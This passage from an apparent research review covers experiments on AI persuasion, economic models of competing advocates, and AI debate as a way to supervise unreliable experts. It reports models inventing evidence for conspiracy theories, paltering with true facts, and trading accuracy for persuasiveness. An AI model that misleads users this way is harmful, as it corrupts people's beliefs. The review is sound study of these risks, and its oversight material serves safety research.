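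Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for on 89% of questions when that answer was correct and 46% when it was incorrect. Most of this gap has nothing to do with Claude, because people who worked alone already chose the correct answer 70% of the time. Accuracy was 12.2 points above that baseline when Claude argued for the truth (82.4%) and 15.1 points below it when Claude argued for a falsehood (55.1%). The 89% and 46% figures imply somewhat different effects, of about 18 and 16 points, but those are also close to each other.

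Here, too, Liu and colleagues point out that the wrong answer had more room to shift accuracy, because accuracy that starts at 70% can rise by 30 points but fall by 70. Odds give a fairer comparison because they don't hit a ceiling in the same way. Measured by odds, Claude was about equally persuasive in both directions. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 when it argued for one, and the odds of an incorrect answer by about 1.9 when it argued for one. The human persuaders were weaker but also equally persuasive in both directions, raising accuracy by 7.8 points when they argued for the truth and lowering it by 7.8 when they argued for falsehoods.

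A follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was less encouraging. The model raised its audience's accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for falsehoods. The effect was larger for falsehoods even when measured in odds (2.2 against 1.7). A similar advocate that argued for the truth half the time would leave its audience about 4.6 points less accurate than if they hadn't talked to it.

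The models' confident tone may be part of the explanation. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" more often than the human persuaders did, and in the researchers' statistical model this accounted for some of Claude's lead. A persuader can use such words as easily for a false answer as for a true one. However, this analysis was exploratory and counted the words without examining how the persuaders used them.

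### Conspiracy theories

If everyone starts out undecided, neither side has much more room than the other to change people's beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) took this approach in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue. An AI model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, and the participant rated their confidence again.

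An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory almost always meant arguing for a falsehood. In every experiment except the third, the model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The table shows how far average belief moved and what share of the model's supporting claims were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Change when arguing against the theory | Change when arguing for it | False claims when arguing for it |
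|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and the small differences could be due to chance. Removing its safeguards had almost no effect, because the standard version already argued for the theory in 97% of conversations. Among the newer models in the fourth experiment, Claude and Grok shifted belief slightly more when promoting the conspiracy theory, while Gemini shifted it more when debunking it. Because there was no control group, these results are before-and-after changes rather than strict measures of persuasion. Costello and colleagues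 left out a control group because belief had barely moved in those of similar earlier experiments.

One participant suspected that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence for this, and the participant's confidence rose from 49 to 99 in one conversation.

In the first experiment, people also rated the AI's arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative when it was misleading them. Their trust in AI in general rose more too. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against the theory was also challenging their judgement. A company that judged its chatbot by such ratings would not find out that the chatbot was misleading people.

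### Where the truth did better

Averages can hide differences in who moves and how far. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The model arguing for the theory mostly persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while the model arguing against it persuaded a smaller number to abandon it almost completely. Starting positions may partly explain this difference, because average belief started at 55, and a person who starts at 70 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

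False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants read that the AI might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The belief of the participant who worried about chemical spraying fell from 99 to 10. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, but they kept their new views.

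This suggests that a second speaker can repair the damage done by the first, but the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The correction came immediately, the model giving it had the full transcript, and the researchers had just admitted to the deception, none of which happens when a chatbot misleads someone at home.

Truth had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in support rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically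 significant.

Belief had moved about as far in both directions, so something other than belief must have held people back from sharing. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, AI could mislead many people who would then mislead few others. For ethical reasons, nobody in the experiment posted anything, so this remains untested.

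### What the listener already knows

Choosing undecided people makes the comparison clean, but they may also be the people least able to recognise a falsehood. The four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* included questions that people felt sure about as well as ones they didn't. The questions covered subjects such as physics, probability and logic, and people got only about half of them right on their own.

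On the questions people were least sure of, GPT-4.5 persuaded them of a false answer 82% of the time and a true answer 76% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On questions where people began with high confidence, those who were wrong changed their minds more often than those who were right. On the first question of each session in the first two experiments, the AI succeeded 84% of the time with true answers and 57% with false ones. In part of the third experiment, the figures were 81% and 48%.

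When the AI stated an answer without arguing for it, people switched to 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones, so the true answers were not simply more plausible. True answers had an advantage only in conversation, which suggests that people who know something about a subject can use that knowledge to test an argument. These comparisons were exploratory, except for the one on the least certain questions, and the advantage did not appear on the first question of the third experiment.

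The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders, again on questions that people felt sure about. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, while the humans succeeded 65% and 33% of the time. The advantage for truth was statistically clear for the humans and borderline for GPT-5, but the experiment was too small to show whether the size of that advantage really differed between them.

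Persuasiveness was also a poor guide to accuracy in these figures. The persuader always disagreed with the listener, who had been right half the time. After talking to a human, listeners were right about 66% of the time, the average of the 65% who accepted a true answer and the 67% who resisted a false one. After talking to GPT-5, which was more persuasive, they were right about 58% of the time.

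The human persuaders may have had difficulty with falsehoods partly because they sometimes knew the answer was false. They succeeded only 26% of the time when arguing for a false answer they had rejected themselves, compared with 43% for false answers they believed. GPT-5 seems to have been less affected by this problem.

A listener could also learn from experience that an advocate is unreliable. In the third experiment, an AI argued for an answer in each of four rounds, then tried to talk people out of a correct answer in a fifth. When people saw the right answer after each round, an AI that had always been right succeeded 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been right succeeded 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

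The quiz takers who talked to Claude seem to have done better. Their compliance with its false arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their compliance with its true ones did not fall significantly. Their advantage was probably that they could answer 70% of the questions unaided, so they could sometimes tell when Claude was arguing for a wrong answer. After they had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Claude argued against, their compliance on later questions was 61%, compared with 73% otherwise. But people tend to consult an AI about things they don't know, which makes them less likely to notice when it is wrong.

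### More persuasive, less accurate

Most political positions are neither true nor false, so researchers can't measure how often judges reach the right answer, but they can check the individual claims that an advocate makes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest test of what makes those claims persuasive and what happens to their accuracy. In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 issues. An automated system checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.84.

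The researchers tested which changes make a model more persuasive. Making the model bigger, with ten times as much computing power in the initial training, added only about 1.6 points. Giving it information about the listener added 0.4 points on average. The instructions mattered more. A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could, a gain of 27%. Instructions to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or draw out the listener's own views first were all less effective.

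The biggest gains, of up to 51%, came from post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from its initial mass of text. The researchers tried two methods. In one, a model learned to imitate conversations that had proved persuasive. In the other, they trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The second method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

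Accuracy usually suffered when persuasion improved.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open models imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Open models send the highest-scoring reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 replaces the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Most persuasive combination of methods, compared with the average | +6.5 | −14.0 |

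Telling the models to concentrate on information also made their claims less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The most persuasive combination moved people by 15.9 points. It made about 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average set-up made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about sixteen accurate claims instead of five. It isn't obvious that they would come away knowing less, and nobody tested what they had learned.

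### Do the false claims do the persuading?

Inaccurate claims might be persuasive in themselves, perhaps because a model can tailor an invented statistic to the argument. Or they might be a by-product of pushing a model to produce more facts, since it may run out of those it has good grounds for and start guessing. If the errors are only a by-product, developers could remove them without making an honest advocate any less persuasive.

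The political experiments suggest that inaccurate claims are a by-product of making many claims, rather than a source of persuasiveness. In one test, researchers told a large open model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to reveal much either way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared all the experimental conditions and found that those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. This fits the later finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that claim density accounts for much of AI's persuasive advantage over humans.

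The results of the conspiracy experiments were different. In the third one, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against the theories were about as persuasive as before, but its arguments for them became much less persuasive, raising belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9.

Part of this drop came from the model changing sides. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard version's. This was probably because the accurate claims it could find for a false theory were less convincing, rather than because it made fewer claims, since the average number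 of substantive claims per conversation, counting both sides, hardly changed (12.6 before and 12.0 after).

These results are compatible. On most political questions, plenty of facts favour each side, so an advocate gains little by inventing more. For a false theory about a specific event, the most convincing evidence would be a document or witness that doesn't exist. A ban on invention therefore weakens the advocate for the falsehood considerably while barely affecting the advocate for the truth. However, the third experiment was not separately preregistered, and the new instruction may have changed the model's tone as well as its factual claims.

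Models that made more false claims were not reliably more persuasive. When arguing for conspiracy theories, 89% of Gemini's claims were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, yet Claude changed people's beliefs more. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be strong evidence, but it suggests that a moderate share of false claims is enough to persuade people.

An accurate advocate can also be dishonest. Belief still rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the standard GPT-4o argued for a theory. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, an advocate for the theory that NASA faked the Moon landings could truthfully say that the agency erased its original recordings of the Apollo 11 broadcast, and not mention that copies survive. A fact-checker who checked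 each claim separately would find nothing wrong.

Developers can still give truth an advantage. The fourth model in the last conspiracy experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was also allowed to invent evidence. It argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and mostly argued against it instead. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points among the people it was meant to convince. The other three models complied at least 88% of the time, so this was one developer's choice and not an automatic result of making a model more capable. That choice also protects only the people who use that developer's model. Anyone can download a small open model like Llama 3.1 8B, train it to persuade, and leave out the instruction to be accurate.

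## When does economic theory say that rival persuaders reveal the truth?

A rival advocate might protect people whom a developer's own choices leave exposed. Economists have studied this possibility for decades in work on lawyers, lobbyists and sellers. Persuaders in their models care only about what the listener does. Rivalry reveals all the information in some of these models, but wastes evidence or rewards a false story in others.

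### Advocates who can hide facts but not forge them

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies advocates who can withhold facts but cannot invent them. Suppose a farmer sues a factory for polluting a stream, and a judge has to set the damages. With no evidence, the judge would award £50,000. Both sides have copies of the four relevant documents. Two prove extra losses of £20,000 and £10,000. The other two prove that the farmer lost less than it seems, which reduces the award by £15,000 and £5,000. The correct award is therefore £60,000.

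This judge is naive and adds up whatever documents arrive without asking what is missing. If only the farmer appears, he produces the two documents that help him and wins £80,000. If only the factory appears, the award is £30,000. If both appear, the judge sees all four documents and awards £60,000. Any withheld document would move the award up or down, so one side always gains by producing it.

A sceptical judge may not need the second advocate. Suppose only the farmer knows how much he lost, but he can prove it, and the judge knows that he can. A farmer with the largest possible loss will prove it. Silence then implies a smaller loss, so a farmer with the next largest loss will prove his too, and so on until only a farmer with the smallest loss has no reason to speak. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker does not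 need competition between advocates, and that a naive one can rely on it if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed. People talking to a chatbot are probably closer to the naive case, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners hardly noticed when a persuader was inaccurate.

Rivals do not necessarily have opposed interests in each fact. Two sellers may compete, but if each can document only its own product, neither can reveal what the other hides. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, modelled markets where some buyers fail to draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. They found that competition does not necessarily protect those buyers, and neither does the presence of more sophisticated ones.

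The courtroom result also fails if only one side has a document. If the factory has no copy of the document that lowers the loss by £15,000, the farmer withholds it and wins £75,000.

Forgery does more damage. Suppose both sides can forge documents freely and the judge cannot tell which are real. If the farmer adds three forgeries worth £10,000 each and the factory adds one, the naive judge awards £80,000, and the award depends on who forges more. A more careful judge would ignore every document, because the farmer would submit anything that raised the award, whatever he had lost. That judge would return to £50,000, so the advocates' documents would make no difference. Rivalry becomes useful again if the factory can prove that a document is forged. Irving and colleagues make roughly this assumption when they say that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

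Advocates may withhold even genuine facts if presenting them takes money or effort. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that adding advocates can then leave the listener worse off. An advocate who expects someone else's evidence to correct the listener has less reason to present their own. An AI advocate can state a fact with almost no money or effort, but in a debate with a word limit, each fact takes up space that another could have used.

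### Advocates who choose what to find out

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) asked when an advocate can persuade a listener to act differently even though the listener understands exactly what the advocate is doing. In their model, the advocate chooses in advance how to investigate the question and must report the result truthfully. The listener knows how the investigation works and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

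Their best-known example is a prosecutor. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect test, the judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants. But the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and so orders a test that comes back positive for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant who tests positive is then guilty with probability

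0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

That is just enough, so the judge convicts all 60.

Nobody lied, and the judge reasoned correctly. The prosecutor raised the conviction rate from 0% to 60%, yet the judge was right about 70 defendants (the 30 guilty and the 40 innocent people who tested negative), the same number as with no evidence. The prosecutor supplied just enough information to change the verdicts and withheld what would have made them more accurate.

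*Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026) describes an earlier model in which a single persuader must report truthfully but can choose when to report. The persuader doesn't blur the facts, but the listener again gains nothing from following the reports.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, worked out the most that a lone AI adviser of this kind could help. A user has to answer n yes-or-no questions, and the adviser knows the answers but wants the user to say "yes" as often as possible. If the user would get R₀ questions right alone, they get at most (n + R₀)/2 right on average with the adviser's help, so the adviser removes at most half of their expected mistakes. For example, someone who would get 6 out of 10 right alone would average at most 8 with the adviser.

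That is the best case. If the questions are unrelated, the adviser can treat each one as the prosecutor treated each defendant, and the user gains nothing. When the answers are linked, a message about one question also reveals something about the others, so the user can learn some of the truth. Yachbes and Tardos found a set of six linked questions on which the user gets about 26% more answers right than they would alone.

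### Adding a defence lawyer

Suppose a defence lawyer, who wants as many acquittals as possible, can also order tests. The prosecutor's test has left 60 people facing conviction, half of them innocent. A second test that identifies the 30 innocent people would halve the number of convictions, so the defence orders it. More generally, the defence gains from another test whenever the judge is about to convict someone who might be innocent, and the prosecutor gains from one whenever the judge is about to acquit someone who might be guilty. Testing therefore stops only when no doubt remains, and the judge's accuracy rises from 70% to 100%.

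This works because either side can add to what the other has revealed. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that competition can increase or decrease how much advocates reveal, depending on what each can add alone. Roughly, whatever the others reveal, each advocate must be able to add enough to produce any more informative outcome. When this holds, competing advocates reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever each of them wants.

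The condition can fail. Suppose the prosecution has a ledger written in code, the defence has the key, and the judge needs both to read it. If each side expects the other to withhold its evidence, producing its own changes nothing, so both can stay silent even if both would prefer the judge to read the ledger.

The model also assumes that an advocate can add information but never take it away. This is true for a listener who updates perfectly, because they can always ignore a useless message. But a real listener may lose track of a good argument when the other side adds many weak ones.

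The number of rivals also matters when they are not direct opponents. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models several similar persuaders who each promote their own proposal to one listener. Each reveals more as the number of persuaders grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit, as that number approaches infinity.

Some laboratory evidence supports the basic prediction. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, had people play these games. A lone persuader used a noisy test, as the theory predicts, and the listener went along with it. Two competing persuaders, who revealed their information publicly one after the other, together revealed more than the lone persuader did.

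### Several AI advisers with aims of their own

A prosecutor and a defence lawyer want opposite things, whereas companies that build AI systems usually want their users to do well but also have interests of their own. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a user can get good advice from several AI systems when none fully shares the user's aims.

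Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and each is right for half of the patients. The right drug is worth 10 points to the patient and the wrong one 4. Each company's payoff is the patient's points, plus 4 if the doctor prescribes its own drug or minus 4 if the doctor prescribes its rival's.

Company A wants every patient to get drug A. If the doctor went along with this, patients would average 7 points, company A 11 and company B 3. But company B can offer the doctor an honest system, which would raise the average to 10 for both patients and company B, so the doctor would switch to it. Company A would drop from 11 to 10, but it can't win the doctor back with worse advice. The doctor therefore stays with the honest system, even though neither company set out to be honest.

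The companies' biases cancel out here, because the average of their two scores is exactly the patient's score. Collina and colleagues generalise this. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the true state of the world is y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to company i. They require weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

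|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

So some weighted mix of the companies' aims must come within ε of the user's aims, though nobody has to know the weights. Mathematicians call the set of all weighted mixes the convex hull.

In any Nash equilibrium, where no company can do better by changing its system alone, the theorem guarantees that the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. The proof follows the drug example. If the gap were larger, switching to the ideal advice would raise the weighted average of the companies' scores, so at least one company would gain. That company could make the switch happen alone by offering the ideal system, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

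The condition fails when all the companies share a bias. If both drug companies prefer any prescription to none, no mix of their aims will match the aims of a patient who needs no drug. The chatbot market would have the same problem if every company wanted to keep users talking longer, and adding more such companies would not help.

### What the guarantee assumes

The first version of the theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that all the AI systems see the same evidence, and that any one of them could tell the user enough to identify the best action. The user knows how each system behaves, questions them optimally, and updates perfectly on the answers. The companies fix their systems in advance and have already reached an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games. Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized".

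A second version allows for a less perfect user, who reports their current beliefs honestly and is more likely to pick better actions but doesn't always do so. It requires long conversations, and the user's and the systems' information must overlap in a particular way, so that knowing one makes the other less useful. With two possible actions, the formulas give a length of about 120 trillion rounds to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% reliability. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations might reach that accuracy far sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

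In the third and most realistic version, the user tries all the systems, picks the one that gives the best results, and then consults only that one. This version requires the mix of aims, an equilibrium, and a user who can judge and use the systems well, but no special assumption about the evidence. It also shows that a listener doesn't always have to hear every side, because competition can work through the choice of adviser, as long as people choose based on how good the results are.

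However, consulting several biased sources is not enough to reveal the truth. Collina and colleagues show this with another courtroom, where two-thirds of defendants are guilty and the judge acquits when the odds are even. Each lawyer's system behaves as if it were the only one. The prosecutor's system reveals nothing, because without evidence the judge convicts everyone. The defence's system clears all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. Those it clears are equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge acquits them all. After listening to both systems, the judge is right about two-thirds of the defendants, the same as with no advice. If the two systems had been designed in response to each other, the judge would have been right about everyone.

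Someone who asks three chatbots the same question today gets no assurance from the theorem unless the companies have adjusted to one another on that kind of question.

### What the experiments tested

Most of the experiments by Collina and colleagues test whether a weighted mix of AI systems' aims can match a user's. In one, GPT-4.1 mini stood in for a person with everyday moral intuitions and rated 1,000 ethical scenarios. The same model then rated them under 100 rewordings of its instructions, to imitate 100 failed attempts to match that person's values. The best weighted combination of these 100 sets of ratings had about 52% less error than the best single set. With people's average movie ratings as the target, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on the weighting method. A simple average did poorly, and for movies it was worse than the best single set.

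They also compared individual Americans' survey answers with those of nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models again matched people better than any single model did, and the match generally improved as they added models.

A further experiment simulated the competition itself in small games with up to six AI systems. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second system significantly improved the user's result. But the experiment calculated these results from tables of payoffs, without real companies competing for users or real people deciding whom to believe.

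Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many systems would be enough if every developer aimed at the user's values and missed at random. With ten possible actions and ten possible states, about 415 independent systems are enough for a 95% chance of bringing the simple average within 0.1 of the user's aims, and the user could still lose up to 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. Fewer would often be enough, especially with better weights than a simple average. But the formula assumes that the systems' errors are independent, and today's leading models come from a handful of companies, are trained on similar data, and may make similar mistakes.

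### One system for everyone

The same theorem assumes that all users want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different aims. If each company can offer each user a personalised system, companies compete separately for each user, and everyone does nearly as well as they would with an aligned adviser. But there are equilibria in which the systems reveal essentially nothing if each company must offer the same system to everyone. A company may withhold a fact because of how some users would act on it, and with a single system it has to withhold that fact from all users.

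This is a more favourable view of personalisation than the usual worry that AI will exploit what it knows about a listener, but both can be right. A persuader who can speak to each listener privately can exploit each one separately if it has no rivals, but if it has rivals, it must offer each listener something better than those rivals do.

The follow-up also uses a weaker benchmark for success. Companies may now have different information, so the benchmark is the best advice an aligned adviser could give using only information that every company has. If only one company has studied a drug's side effects, the theorem does not guarantee that users will hear about them.

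### When advocates compete with interpretations

So far, advocates have influenced what evidence the listener sees, but often the evidence is already public and they argue about what it means. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies advocates who offer rival explanations of the same data. The listener adopts the explanation that fits the data best, meaning the one under which the data were most probable, and then updates as if it were true.

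Suppose a hospital tries a new treatment on eight patients. The first two do not recover and the next six do. Beforehand, the judge thinks the treatment is as likely to work as not, and that three-quarters of patients recover if it works and a quarter if it doesn't. Each patient's result is in fact independent of the others. Six recoveries and two failures are 81 times as likely if the treatment works, so a judge who reads the data correctly should be about 99% sure that it does.

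An advocate against the treatment points out that the hospital moved to a new ward after the second patient. The move made no difference, but the advocate claims that everyone recovers in the new ward, so only the first two patients are evidence about the treatment. Neither of them recovered, which is nine times as likely if the treatment doesn't work as if it does. A judge who accepts this story is therefore only 10% sure that the treatment works.

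The false ward story also fits the results about 55 times better than the correct explanation does. The chance of seeing exactly this sequence of results was about 0.6% under the correct explanation and about 31% under the ward story, because six of the eight results are certain if that story is true. An honest advocate who can offer only the correct explanation therefore loses to an advocate who offers the ward story.

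A less scrupulous advocate for the treatment could do better by claiming that these eight patients were bound to have exactly these results whether or not the treatment works. This story fits the data perfectly, so no other story can beat it, but it also makes the data uninformative, and the judge returns to 50%. More generally, if the judge starts at 50%, a story that leaves them at probability q can have a fit of at most the smaller of 0.5 ÷ q and 0.5 ÷ (1 − q), so only a story that leaves them at 50% can fit perfectly. Competition for the best fit therefore pushes beliefs back towards where they started, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that it tends to neutralise the data. In this example, the judge does better with two inventive advocates than with the ward story alone, but much worse than with the plain evidence.

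The model's weak point is its assumption that the listener never marks a story down for being contrived. Many people would be suspicious of an explanation put together after the results were known. A practical remedy is to make advocates commit to their explanations before new data come in. The ward story, for example, predicts that every future patient in the new ward will recover, so the first one who doesn't will refute it.

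In *A Model of Competing Narratives*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2020) assume instead that people adopt the narrative and policy that together make their future look best. A narrative here is a claim about what causes what. It has to use real statistics, but it can get the causes wrong.

For example, suppose a country had tariffs in 50 of the last 100 years. The economy did well in half of the years with tariffs and half of the years without, so tariffs made no difference. New factories opened only in years that had both tariffs and a good economy, which was 25 of the 100. An advocate for tariffs says that tariffs bring factories and factories bring prosperity. The figures seem to agree. Factories opened in half of the tariff years and in none of the others. The economy did well in every year when factories opened, but in only a third of the rest (25 of 75). Someone who accepts this chain of causes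 will calculate the chance of a good year with tariffs as

½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔,

and the chance without them as ⅓. The true figure is ½ either way.

Every statistic in the story is correct, but the story reverses cause and effect, because prosperity brought the factories. An opponent who explains this can promise only an even chance of a good year, so people who prefer hopeful stories will choose the tariffs.

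The story does become less attractive as more people act on it. If the country had tariffs in 90 years out of 100, the same calculation would put the chance of a good year at only about 55%. This leaves room for other stories, and opposed narratives with different policies can coexist in Eliaz and Spiegler's model. But a false story is kept in check there because its predicted benefit shrinks, not because anyone refutes it.

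Both models assume that people pick stories by a single rule, but real listeners probably use several. It is also unclear how much AI persuasion depends on interpretation. The research on claim density suggests that much of AI's persuasive effect comes from supplying facts, but facts usually come with some account of why they matter.

### Where the results part

The favourable results depend most on whether the judge can verify what advocates say. The conspiracy experiments fit this part of the theory, because Costello and colleagues' instruction to be accurate mainly weakened the case for the conspiracy theories. Developers can also do more about verification than about the other assumptions, for example by giving the judge a way to check sources. However, verification would not have stopped the ward story or the tariff story, because the facts in both were true.

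Listeners don't always have to be sophisticated. Milgrom and Roberts's naive judge gets the right answer without understanding anyone's motives, because he adjusts the award by the right amount for each true document. The prosecutor's judge has to understand probability perfectly, and still gains nothing until the defence arrives. General cleverness matters less than whether a listener gives true evidence the right weight, and whether a false claim or a false reading of the evidence can outweigh it. We need experiments to find out how often people manage this, because economic theory can't settle it.

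On public questions, rival AI advocates should have fairly equal access to evidence, since they learn from much of the same published material and can search the same web. Access is least equal when one side has private records, such as a company's tests of its own product. The opposing advocate can then object that evidence is missing but can't supply it.

The audience also has to hear both sides, or at least choose well between them. If half of a naive public hears only the farmer and the other half only the factory, the two halves end up £50,000 apart and neither is close to the correct award. Collina and colleagues' third theorem holds when people consult only one adviser, but only if they pick the one that gives the best results. In He and colleagues' study, most liberals and conservatives picked the fact-checker that shared their politics. If people choose advisers that way, a company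 gains few users by making its system more informative, and the theorem no longer applies.

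## Do people judge more accurately after hearing two AI advocates?

Experimenters can test this with any question whose answer they know. They record what judges believe, stage a debate, and check whether the judges are right more often afterward. In two recent studies with human judges, accuracy rose by 7 and 16 percentage points after debate but did not rise after consultancy. Even after debate, 30% of the verdicts were wrong in one study and 42% in the other.

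### Debates about a hidden story

Debate is meant for judges who know less than the advocates, so an experiment needs questions that the experimenter can answer and the judge can't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) created such questions by having human debaters read a long story and showing the judge only the passages they quoted. Judges answered 84% of questions correctly after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The same research group had earlier found no benefit from debates of one or two turns, in which judges could also skim the story. Debate also didn't help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

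Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The three-round debates were about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, and the judge chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Software marked every quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

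| Help the judge received | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The human result is close to the best anyone could expect, since people who have read the stories get about 89% of such difficult questions right. But the judges were a select group, because Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations.

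Even the consultant raised human accuracy by 18 points, though it argued for the wrong answer half the time. This may be because its quotations were checked, which put it in much the same position as Milgrom and Roberts's litigants, who could hide documents but not forge them. A judge can learn a good deal from genuine passages even when a biased adviser picks them.

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as the advocates become more persuasive. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most convincing one without seeing the story or being told which answer was correct. Twenty debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of this selection, then competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo.

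The researchers rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a debater rated d points above its opponent wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Each debater got one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the wrong one. The gap between the two ratings measures the truth advantage. When two copies of the same debater argue against each other, the gap also determines how often the judge is right, so a gap of about 200 points corresponds to 76% accuracy. More persuasive debaters had larger gaps, and judges were more accurate after hearing them.

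With consultants, by contrast, accuracy fell as they became more persuasive, because selecting arguments helped those arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for correct ones. At the extreme, a consultant who always won would leave the judge right exactly half the time.

This is the most encouraging result in the early research because it suggests debate could keep working as AI systems get better at arguing. But the tournament used an AI judge. Persuasiveness also depended mostly on which language model was debating, so some of the improvement may have come from stronger models finding better passages.

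### When the judge has the same evidence

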